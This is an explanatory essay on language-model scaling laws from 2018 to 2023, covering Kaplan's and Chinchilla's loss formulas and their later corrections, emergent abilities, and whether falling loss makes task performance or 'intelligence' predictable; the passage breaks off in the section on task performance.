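# Did the scaling discoveries of 2018 to 2023 show that intelligence emerges predictably from scale?

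## What was discovered between 2018 and 2023, and what was concluded from it

Large language models are computer programs that predict text. Between 2018 and 2023, the largest of them grew from about a hundred million adjustable numbers to more than five hundred billion, and their makers trained them on more text with more hardware. Researchers found that the models' prediction errors fell along smooth curves as the models grew, regular enough to extrapolate to models not yet built. They also reported that some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, appeared in large models but not in small ones. Many people in the industry concluded more broadly that intelligence emerges predictably from scale.

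### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation made mostly of multiplications and additions. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each prediction in its experiments was a list of 50,257 probabilities adding up to one.

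Suppose the text so far is "The kettle had boiled, so she made a cup of". A half-trained model might give "tea" a probability of 0.6, "coffee" 0.2 and "flour" 0.01, and spread the rest over all other words. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next. If that is "tea", the penalty is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. It would be 1.61 for "coffee" and 4.61 for "flour". The training software then works out whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would have reduced the penalty, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. In most of their runs, Kaplan and colleagues made 250,000 rounds of these adjustments, each after about half a million tokens. Nobody has to label anything by hand, because the text already contains the correct next word.

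The adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and their count is its size. The average penalty over a large body of text is the loss, in full the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/n) × the sum, over all n tokens, of ln p(token, given the tokens before it)

A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because no reader could always know, for example, whether a cup held tea or coffee. Researchers often convert the loss L into perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as unsure. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20.

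Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out the nudges costs about twice as much as making the prediction did. That gives the estimate that Kaplan and colleagues use:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

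Training a model with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. "Scale" usually means parameters, training data and training compute together, but the three don't always increase at the same rate. With a fixed amount of compute, a laboratory can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. For a couple of years, most laboratories trained models that were too large, on too little text, to make the best use of their compute.

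All of this is pre-training. Developers of later models add a second stage, post-training, in which they further adjust the parameters using instructions, human ratings or problems whose answers a computer can check.

### Testing it

Loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, to find out whether a model can translate, do arithmetic or answer questions about law. They call the tasks in these benchmarks downstream tasks. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, so blind guessing scores 25 percent. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, and the final sentence alone is not enough to identify it.

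In 2018, the usual way to prepare a model for a benchmark was fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of that one task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularized few-shot prompting, in which the tester leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, into its input, followed by one unsolved case. For the LAMBADA benchmark, each example was a short passage with a blank at the end, followed by the missing word. The paper's largest model got 76.2 percent of the passages right with no examples and 86.4 percent with them. The examples helped partly because they showed that the answer had to be exactly one word. Without them, the model gives some of its probability to longer continuations that are also good English.

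### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the model, a transformer (a type of network then about a year old), to predict the next token in some 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it for each task and beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. In a few lines near the end of the blog post announcing the model, OpenAI was already making the case for scaling. It reported that better language modelling was "well correlated with improvements on downstream tasks" and that training had taken only a month on one machine with eight processors, and reasoned that more compute and data should therefore bring large gains.

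Google followed in October with *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The team hid 15 percent of the tokens in each passage and trained a network to fill the gaps from the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. In a side experiment, they trained six versions with 3 to 24 layers, and accuracy rose with size on every task they compared, even one with only 3,600 labelled examples. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 77.9 percent for the smallest version to 86.6 percent for the largest.

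In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described as a "direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and training data. Without training on any particular task, it could answer some questions, summarise and translate, though much less well than specialised systems. OpenAI expected performance on these tasks to keep improving with more compute and data.

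A month later Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that supporters of scaling have quoted ever since. Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation eventually outperform, by a wide margin, methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge of words and vocal tracts, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features. Each time, Sutton wrote,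 built-in knowledge helped in the short term and pleased the researcher, but progress then stalled, and the breakthrough came from "scaling computation by search and learning".

Sutton's essay contains no curves and does not mention language models. People still used it to justify scaling those models, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton in a 2025 interview (*Richard Sutton*). Sutton called it an interesting question whether language models are an instance of his lesson. He said they use huge amounts of computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

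In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported results from training models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss follows a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as the other two are not the limiting factor. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. In their fits, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide hardly mattered. They concluded that language modelling performance, by which they meant the loss, "improves smoothly and predictably" with scale.

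GPT-3, later in 2020, was the first big test of the power law between compute and loss. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The law held for a further hundredfold increase in compute, with small deviations. On the Penn Treebank, an old standard collection of text, perplexity fell to 20.5, from 35.8 for GPT-2. Performance on most benchmarks improved fairly smoothly with model size, though on a few tasks it hardly changed. Larger models often benefited more from examples in the input.

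For two years after that, laboratories mainly added parameters and kept the amount of training text at around 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at Google's subsidiary DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

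Google's PaLM, also from 2022, was the largest model of the series whose size is public. It scored above chance on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla had not scored above chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed because of its design or training objective. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, took PaLM's result as a sign that more scale had been enough. They gathered dozens of such cases, including arithmetic and question answering in Persian. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance over a long range of sizes and then climbs well above it. They wrote that such abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller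 models".

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) did not disclose the model's size, training compute or dataset, citing competition and safety. It did report that OpenAI had forecast the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and its success rate on part of a programming test from runs that used at most a thousandth. GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10 percent.

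| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | about 110 million | about 7,000 books | Devlin and colleagues; Radford and colleagues |
| BERT (larger version) | 2018 | 340 million | 3.3 billion words | Devlin and colleagues |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | OpenAI |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | Brown and colleagues |
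| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | about 770 billion tokens, inferred from its compute | Wei and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | undisclosed | undisclosed | OpenAI |

Training compute grew faster than model size. OpenAI estimated that training GPT-1 took 0.96 petaflop-days, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Four years later, training PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 30,000 times as much.

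### The conclusion and its parts

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated the conclusion plainly in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", whose central passage the technology writer M.G. Siegler reproduced. Altman wrote that humanity had come to the edge of a new era because deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had worked and "got predictably better with scale", and people had then put more and more resources into it. He said humanity had found an algorithm that could "really, truly learn any distribution of data", or the rules behind the data, and that it gets better at helping people solve hard problems as compute and data increase, "to a shocking degree of precision". He expected this to continue. Axios, in *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), quoted his forecast that "AI is going to get better with scale".

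Altman made the claim quantitative the next year, in *Three Observations* (2025). A model's intelligence, he wrote there, "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources he had in mind are chiefly training compute, data, and the compute spent on running the finished model. If R stands for the resources and k for some constant, the statement amounts to

intelligence ≈ k × log R

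Going from 10 units of resources to 100 then gives the same improvement as going from 100 to 1,000, so steady progress requires spending that multiplies at every step. Altman still saw reason to continue. He held that the economic value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and that anyone willing to spend the money could expect "continuous and predictable gains". He cited the scaling laws as support.

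On the vertical axis of those laws, though, stands the loss, in the units of the kettle example. In Altman's sentence it is intelligence, and he gave no unit for that. To get from one to the other takes several separate claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject the rest. Together with the finding about sudden abilities, they come to five:

1. Loss falls lawfully with scale. A formula fitted to small models gives the loss of much larger ones.
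2. Task performance can be foreseen from that. Someone who knows the scale or the loss of the next model can tell beforehand how well it will translate, calculate or write programs.
3. New abilities appear suddenly at certain sizes, after a long stretch in which smaller models do no better than chance.
4. Scale was the cause. The gains came from more parameters, data and compute, and not mainly from better algorithms, better-chosen text or post-training.
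5. The gains amount to general intelligence, and not only to higher test scores.

Altman uses "predictably" for both loss and task performance, without distinguishing between them. His phrase "with scale" implies that scale is the cause, and his word "intelligence" implies that the result is general intelligence. Wei and colleagues, who reported the sudden abilities, did not claim that these amounted to general intelligence.

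Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. An engineer might forecast a model's loss to the second decimal place without knowing whether the model will be able to add. Scores might rise exactly as forecast because the training text improved as the models grew. A model might do better on every benchmark in use and still be unable to do work that no benchmark covers.

The claim that task performance is predictable also conflicts with the claim that new abilities appear without warning. The phrase "emerges predictably" treats the two as one claim. Wei and colleagues recognized the conflict and opened their paper by contrasting the loss, which scaling laws predict, with abilities that no one would have expected from those laws. OpenAI reported successful forecasts for GPT-4 but added that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict".

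One way to hold both views is to claim foresight only for most tasks, or for averages over many of them, and treat the sudden abilities as exceptions. Another is to argue that a sudden jump can be predicted if the threshold is known, just as water boils suddenly but at a known temperature. Wei and colleagues could not say in advance where the threshold lay for any of the abilities on their list. One can also doubt that the jumps happened at all, and suspect that they were artifacts of the scoring rules.

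## How loss falls as models grow

Researchers fitted curves to the errors of learning programs long before anyone trained a large language model. By the early 1990s, theorists had argued that error should fall as a power of the number of training examples, usually with an exponent of one half or one. With an exponent of one half, quadrupling the number of examples halves the error. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) ran what they believed to be the first broad test of whether deep networks trained on real data behave this way. They varied the amount of training data for networks that handled images, text and speech, and found power laws throughout.

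An engineer could conclude from this that more data would keep helping at a steady rate, but could not work out how well a particular network would do. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues pointed to this gap in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) and fitted a single formula that predicts error from both network size and data set size. The formula fitted closely in both vision and language and extrapolated well, as Rosenfeld reported again in the thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021). With network size fixed, error followed a power law in data size over only part of the range, and the same was true of network size with data fixed, because increasing one stops helping once the other becomes the bottleneck.

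### The three formulas of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues concentrated on language models and covered a far wider range of sizes. Their training text, WebText2, came from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had upvoted. When counting a network's parameters, they made the consequential choice to leave out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, because the results then fell on a cleaner line.

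They studied each ingredient of scale separately. For size, they trained networks of many sizes on the full text until the loss had almost stopped falling. For data, they took one 36-layer network and gave it smaller and smaller portions of the text. For compute, they looked for the network that reached the lowest loss with each given amount, and corrected for the number of tokens processed between adjustments. With N for parameters, D for tokens and C for compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each), the results were:

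L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Each formula assumes that the other ingredients are plentiful, and the one for compute also assumes that the engineer has chosen the best model size for the budget. The exponents are the main finding, since the large constants change with the token vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The formula for parameters predicts a loss of about 4.0 for a network with a million parameters and about 2.4 for one with a billion. This means the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from just under 2 percent to just over 9 percent.

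Over a wide range, a network's shape had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer one with a similar number of parameters. Only networks with fewer than two layers, or with extreme proportions, had losses far from the curve. The type of network did matter. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time. These did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where a good prediction depends on more of the preceding text.

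They trained the models only on WebText2 but also tested them on books and Wikipedia articles. The loss there was somewhat higher, but it fell in parallel with the loss on WebText2. So the curves described more than one collection of web pages, at least for ordinary English prose.

### What a power law costs

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula for compute into

log L = constant − 0.050 × log C

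This is a straight line sloping gently down on a graph with two logarithmic axes. Progress looks steady on the graph because each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by ten. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^(1/0.050), or 2²⁰).

| What grows | Exponent | Tenfold growth multiplies loss by | Growth needed to halve the loss |
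|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute, well divided | 0.050 | 0.89 | about a million times |

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00. Ten times the compute lowers the loss to 2.67, a hundred times to 2.38 and a thousand times to 2.12. The gains shrink slowly, from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Per unit of compute, the last step lowers the loss by less than a hundredth as much as the first. This is what Kaplan and colleagues meant when they wrote that power laws imply diminishing returns.

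Sam Altman's logarithmic formula for intelligence predicts slightly more benefit from scale than a power law does, since its gains do not shrink from one tenfold increase to the next. Kaplan and colleagues tried fitting logarithms to their loss data, but power laws fitted much better. So if Altman's formula is right, it cannot simply be describing the loss curve.

Diminishing returns in loss do not necessarily mean diminishing returns in usefulness. A small reduction in loss might matter a great deal if it comes from, say, getting the last line of a proof right. The curves measure only loss, so they don't show whether returns in usefulness diminish too.

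### Where the first curves had to fail

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves flattening at the top of their range, but they knew the curves must flatten eventually. Their formulas implied that the loss would fall towards zero, which is impossible because text is never perfectly predictable.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also reports that two of its own laws eventually contradict each other. It recommends spending extra compute (C) mostly on larger networks and letting the training text grow only as about C^0.26. Under the data law, the loss can then fall no faster than about C^−0.03. The compute law has the loss falling as C^−0.050, so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The paper estimates that this happens at roughly 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 10⁴ petaflop-days, though these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction,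 and that the laws fail there or earlier. It also offers the conjecture that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in natural language text, at a loss of about 1.7.

In 2020 that point seemed many orders of magnitude away, but two years later Google's PaLM used more compute than that. Much of the contradiction came from the advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. If the text instead grows as the square root of compute, the data law lets the loss fall as about C^−0.048. That is nearly parallel to the compute law, so the two laws cross only at an amount of compute far out of reach.

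They also warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements", and compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which doesn't reveal the particular inventions behind it. They said they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it hard to tell where the laws could be trusted.

### Chinchilla

Researchers disagreed on how fast the training text should grow with the network. Hestness and colleagues found that it should grow faster than the network, and Kaplan and colleagues found that it should grow more slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues found by three methods that the two should grow at the same rate.

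"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" first describes training networks of fixed sizes, from 70 million to 10 billion parameters, for four different lengths of time each. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, it then identifies the run with the lowest loss. The best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is the amount of compute.

They next fixed the compute at nine levels and varied the size of the network at each level. Within the same budget, a small network could process more text than a large one. At every level, the loss fell and then rose as size increased, so the best network was between the extremes. The best size grew in proportion to C^0.49, where C is the compute.

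Finally they fitted a formula to the final losses of all the runs, of the kind that Rosenfeld and colleagues had introduced:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest possible loss, that of an ideal predictor that uses all the information in the preceding text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. According to this formula, the model size that minimizes loss for a given amount of compute C grows as C^0.46.

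The formula shows what was wrong with Gopher. With the unrounded constants (α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849), it gives these losses for Gopher and Chinchilla:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.221 | 0.142 |
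| Predicted loss | 1.97 | 1.92 |

Gopher was so large that its limited size added almost nothing to its loss, while its limited training text added four times as much. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher's, but training on more text lowered it by 0.08. By these constants, even an infinitely large network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have had a loss of 1.91.

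As expected, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of writing and computer code. Hoffmann and colleagues were somewhat cautious about such comparisons, because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen the test passages. In a smaller and cleaner trial, they trained two networks with 10²¹ FLOP each. One had 4.74 billion parameters, close to the size that Kaplan's rule recommends, and the other had 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller network ended with the lower loss.

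This overturned the practical advice of 2020. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a network about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times the text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about 3.2 times. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the old rule gives a network about 155 times as large and 6.5 times the text, while the new rule multiplies both by about 32. Around Chinchilla's budget, the new rule gives about 20 tokens per parameter. By this rule, a network the size of GPT-3 would have needed about 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times the number it was trained on.

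None of this contradicted the basic finding that loss falls smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues had published very straight lines for the loss of networks trained in one particular way, which was not the best way.

The floor also changes the arithmetic of diminishing returns. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) compares the two relations. In Kaplan's work, the whole loss falls with compute, with an exponent of 0.057 (0.050 after correction). In Hoffmann's, only the part above the floor falls, with an exponent of about 0.178, so ten times the compute removes a third of that part and about 50 times removes half. Because the total can never fall below the floor, E, no amount of compute could halve a loss of 2. The 2020 formula does imply that halving the loss takes a million times the compute, but this describes models that are still far above the floor.

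### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Engineers usually raise it over a short warm-up at the start of training and lower it towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this schedule for very long runs but measured losses partway through, before the lowering had taken effect. Those losses were therefore higher than they would have been if the schedule had been planned for shorter runs.

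Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the explanation, though plausible, accounts for very little of the discrepancy. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected its peculiarities one at a time, using more than 900 training runs. They tracked the exponent that links the best model size to compute. Kaplan's figure was originally 0.88, later adjusted to 0.73, and Hoffmann's was 0.50.

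On one of their two data sets, Porian and colleagues' reproduction gave an exponent of 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the computation in the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out, and to 0.60 when they also shortened the warm-up for small networks. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same warm-up for every size, and it was so long that the smallest networks should have finished training before it ended. Hoffmann and colleagues had thought the decisive step was lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, but adding this step only reduced the exponent to 0.57. When Porian and colleagues instead tuned the learning rate and other training settings separately for each size, they got 0.50 without lowering the learning rate at the end.

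Pearce and Song assumed that Hoffmann's formula was correct and calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have seen. The embedding table makes up a negligible share of a large model, but in a network with about ten million other parameters it accounts for half of the total. Pearce and Song simulated twenty networks in Kaplan's range of sizes, left the embeddings out of the count, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. To check this, they trained five tiny networks and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

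Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to the way of counting, while in Porian's experiments it accounts for well under half. They agree that the learning rate's final decline did not cause the gap, that Hoffmann's answer of about 0.50 is right, and that the errors came from small networks. The agreement on 0.50 matters most for the claim that loss is predictable, because it means that independent teams got the same answer once they had removed the known errors. The errors in small networks are a concern, because the main appeal of scaling laws is that researchers can use cheap small models to predict how expensive large ones will perform.

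### Refitting the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann's own constants contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the paper, by measuring the position and colour of each dot. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

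The formula with the published constants fitted the recovered points badly. One cause was rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the text term by about 13 percent for a typical data set. The other was a faulty setting that made the fitting software stop before it had found the best values. Hoffmann's team confirmed this fault. It had also made the margins of error so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, when the team had made fewer than 500.

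The faulty constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20, the ratio that its other two methods supported, and the refit also gives about 20. The correction therefore removed a contradiction and strengthened the main result. It also raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and shrank the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla from about 0.05 to 0.03. Under the new constants, an infinitely large network trained on Gopher's text would reach 1.95, clearly better than Chinchilla's 1.97, whereas the old constants made the two nearly equal. The new constants are uncertain, since the standard error of the 2085 is almost 1,300.

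Other researchers had already built on the old values. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a web summary of the refit by the research institute Epoch AI, gives examples including work on the cost of running models, a study of the carbon footprint of training, and a popular essay on whether the world would run out of text.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts Hoffmann and colleagues listed for all fifty networks differ from what the standard calculation gives for those designs, by up to 15.2 percent. They redid the fit with each set of counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 training tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor moved the ratio but kept it constant as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count distorted the fit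 more, because it changes small networks by a large percentage and large ones hardly at all, which tilts the curve. Leaving out the embedding table has a similar effect, so this result fits Pearce and Song's account of what went wrong in 2020.

### Other kinds of data, and why power laws appear

Kaplan and colleagues had guessed that their laws would also hold for images, audio and video. Later in 2020, Tom Henighan and colleagues, a team that overlapped with Kaplan's, reported similar laws for images, video and mathematics. The curves are therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of English prose.

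One proposed cause is the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which examples can differ. A simple learner might store answers at N points and handle each new case by using the nearest one. Halving the typical distance to the nearest point takes twice as many points if the cases lie along a line, four times as many if they fill a square, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If the error is proportional to this distance, it falls as N^(−1/d), a power law whose exponent is small when d is large. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan developed an argument of this kind for neural networks. In a review of such theories in *Coupled Scaling*, Wang (2026) noted that the argument depends on assumptions about how smooth the function to be learned is. Other theories start from the patterns in the data rather than its geometry. In these theories, if a model learns common patterns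 before rare ones, and the importance of the patterns falls off as a power law, then the remaining loss does too.

Both ideas help explain power laws, but neither guarantees that the line stays straight. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed broken power laws, in which the curve on logarithmic axes consists of several straight stretches joined by smooth bends. These formulas can fit curves that a single power law cannot, including some in which performance gets worse before it gets better. A single power law may fit the measurements from before a bend well, but a forecast based on it will go wrong at the bend.

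The well-known data sets contain some irregularities. Kaplan and colleagues found a lump in their curve where networks went from one layer to two, and left the one-layer networks out of their fits. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line linking compute to the lowest loss curves slightly. They got different slopes when they fitted the first, middle and last thirds of their points separately, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for very large models.

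### How well the laws have held up

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the general shape of the curves, but the details vary considerably. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers models that produce text by gradually filling in a scrambled passage instead of writing from left to right. For these models too, size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. But the best model for a given budget is smaller than Hoffmann's rule recommends and needs 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text, and the floor on loss is higher. Because the floor depends on the kind of model, it cannot be purely a property of language, as it would be if E were the loss of an ideal predictor.

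The best model size also depends on the training text. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their analyses on computer code and got an exponent of 0.53 for the best size, compared with 0.50 on a collection of web pages. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which better text called for fewer tokens per parameter. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that Hoffmann's formula gives a best size of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's computing budget, while the valley method on a different collection of text gives 73 billion. That is a wide spread for a rule that laboratories used to plan very expensive training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained on less text than they had, so their formula does not cover laboratories that have to reuse the same pages many times.

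Wang's review covers research on whether a change of method alters the exponent or only shifts the curve up or down. In some experiments, a new network design or training method made the loss fall faster with scale. In others, the exponent stayed the same and the new method had the same effect as a fixed percentage increase in data or compute. This matters for long-range forecasts because the benefit of a better exponent grows with scale, while the relative benefit of a fixed percentage increase stays constant.

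A close fit also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Skaling* (2026) compared Hoffmann's formula with a rival that combines features of his and Kaplan's. On one large set of training runs, both accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in loss. Yet when extended to larger models, Hoffmann's formula had about three times the rival's error. When fitted to only part of the runs, it had about six times the rival's error on the most distant forecasts. The rival was not more accurate in every comparison, so these results don't justify replacing one formula with the other.

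In *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues examined why scaling laws so often fail in small models. They wrote that, six years on, the laws "have yet to fully deliver" on the promise of cheap experiments. They fitted curves to networks of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. The results depended on how carefully they tuned the training settings. They could not find a law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but one became visible with 64 and was accurate with 256. Small networks were much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

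The scaling law holds even for networks that train in under an hour, but its smooth curve describes the best runs at each size. An ordinary run can have a much higher loss. Researchers who compare a carefully tuned large model with carelessly tuned small ones will therefore see loss fall more steeply than scale alone would cause.

Laboratories no longer always aim for the best use of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of people to use a model also has to pay to run it, and a smaller model costs less to run. Many developers therefore train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. They can still use Hoffmann's formula, which predicts the loss for any combination of model size and amount of text, but researchers have tested it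 less at such high ratios of text to size.

### Is it a law?

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its molecules. Similarly, someone who knows only a network's size and the amount of training text can say a lot about its loss without knowing how it works inside. But the comparison makes scaling laws look more general and better understood than they are. The gas law has the same constant for every gas, whereas the constants of a scaling law change with the text, the vocabulary, the type of network and sometimes the training method. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules and know roughly where it fails. Scaling laws have several partial derivations and no agreed limits. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, observed that a scaling law may summarize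 what happens without fully explaining its causes.

The case for taking the curves seriously rests more on their forecasts than on how well they fit existing data. GPT-3 stayed close to the 2020 curve, and OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from far smaller runs. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted loss against model size at fixed compute budgets of up to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the model size they chose for a run with nearly two hundred times as much compute worked well. These successes are unlikely to be due to chance, but they come from laboratories that controlled their own data and methods, and laboratories have little reason to publish failed forecasts.

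The claim that loss falls predictably with scale is therefore well supported, provided that the kind of text and the training method stay the same and training is tuned properly at every size. Under those conditions, researchers can fit a formula to smaller models and use it to predict the loss of much larger ones with useful accuracy. This regularity depends on how the models are trained, and it is not a law of nature or of intelligence. Loss has fallen smoothly, with shrinking gains, in nearly every setting that researchers have examined carefully. The numbers in the formula differ between settings, however, so anyone who changes the text or the method has to measure them again.

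## Whether lower loss made task performance predictable

A laboratory that can forecast the loss of its next model still has to find out what the model will be able to do. Its customers want to translate contracts and repair programs, and they can't tell from a loss of 1.9 whether the model can do either. In a passage that afairless (2023) reproduces in *What I Read*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu wrote that scaling laws can help predict the loss, but anyone who wants to know when AI will reach some level of performance must first find a way to interpret that loss.

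Average loss is hard to interpret because most of the tokens in it have little to do with any given task. Suppose that one token in ten thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that goes from giving the right answers a probability of 1 percent to nearly 100 percent has learned arithmetic, but its loss has fallen by only 4.6 divided by 10,000, or less than 0.0005. By Hoffmann's original formula, the improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla was about a hundred times as large. A model could therefore learn arithmetic without visibly changing its loss curve, or lower its loss a good deal by getting better at surnames and punctuation.

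Brown and colleagues averaged each of their eight GPT-3 models' scores over 42 benchmarks, and the average rose steadily with model size. Scores on individual tasks were much less regular. In three-digit addition, the model with 13 billion parameters got fewer than one sum in ten right, while the one with 175 billion got about 80 percent. On the Word in Context test, even the largest model stayed near chance. If forty tasks each improve sharply at a different model size, their average will look smooth, but no one can use it to predict which task will improve next.

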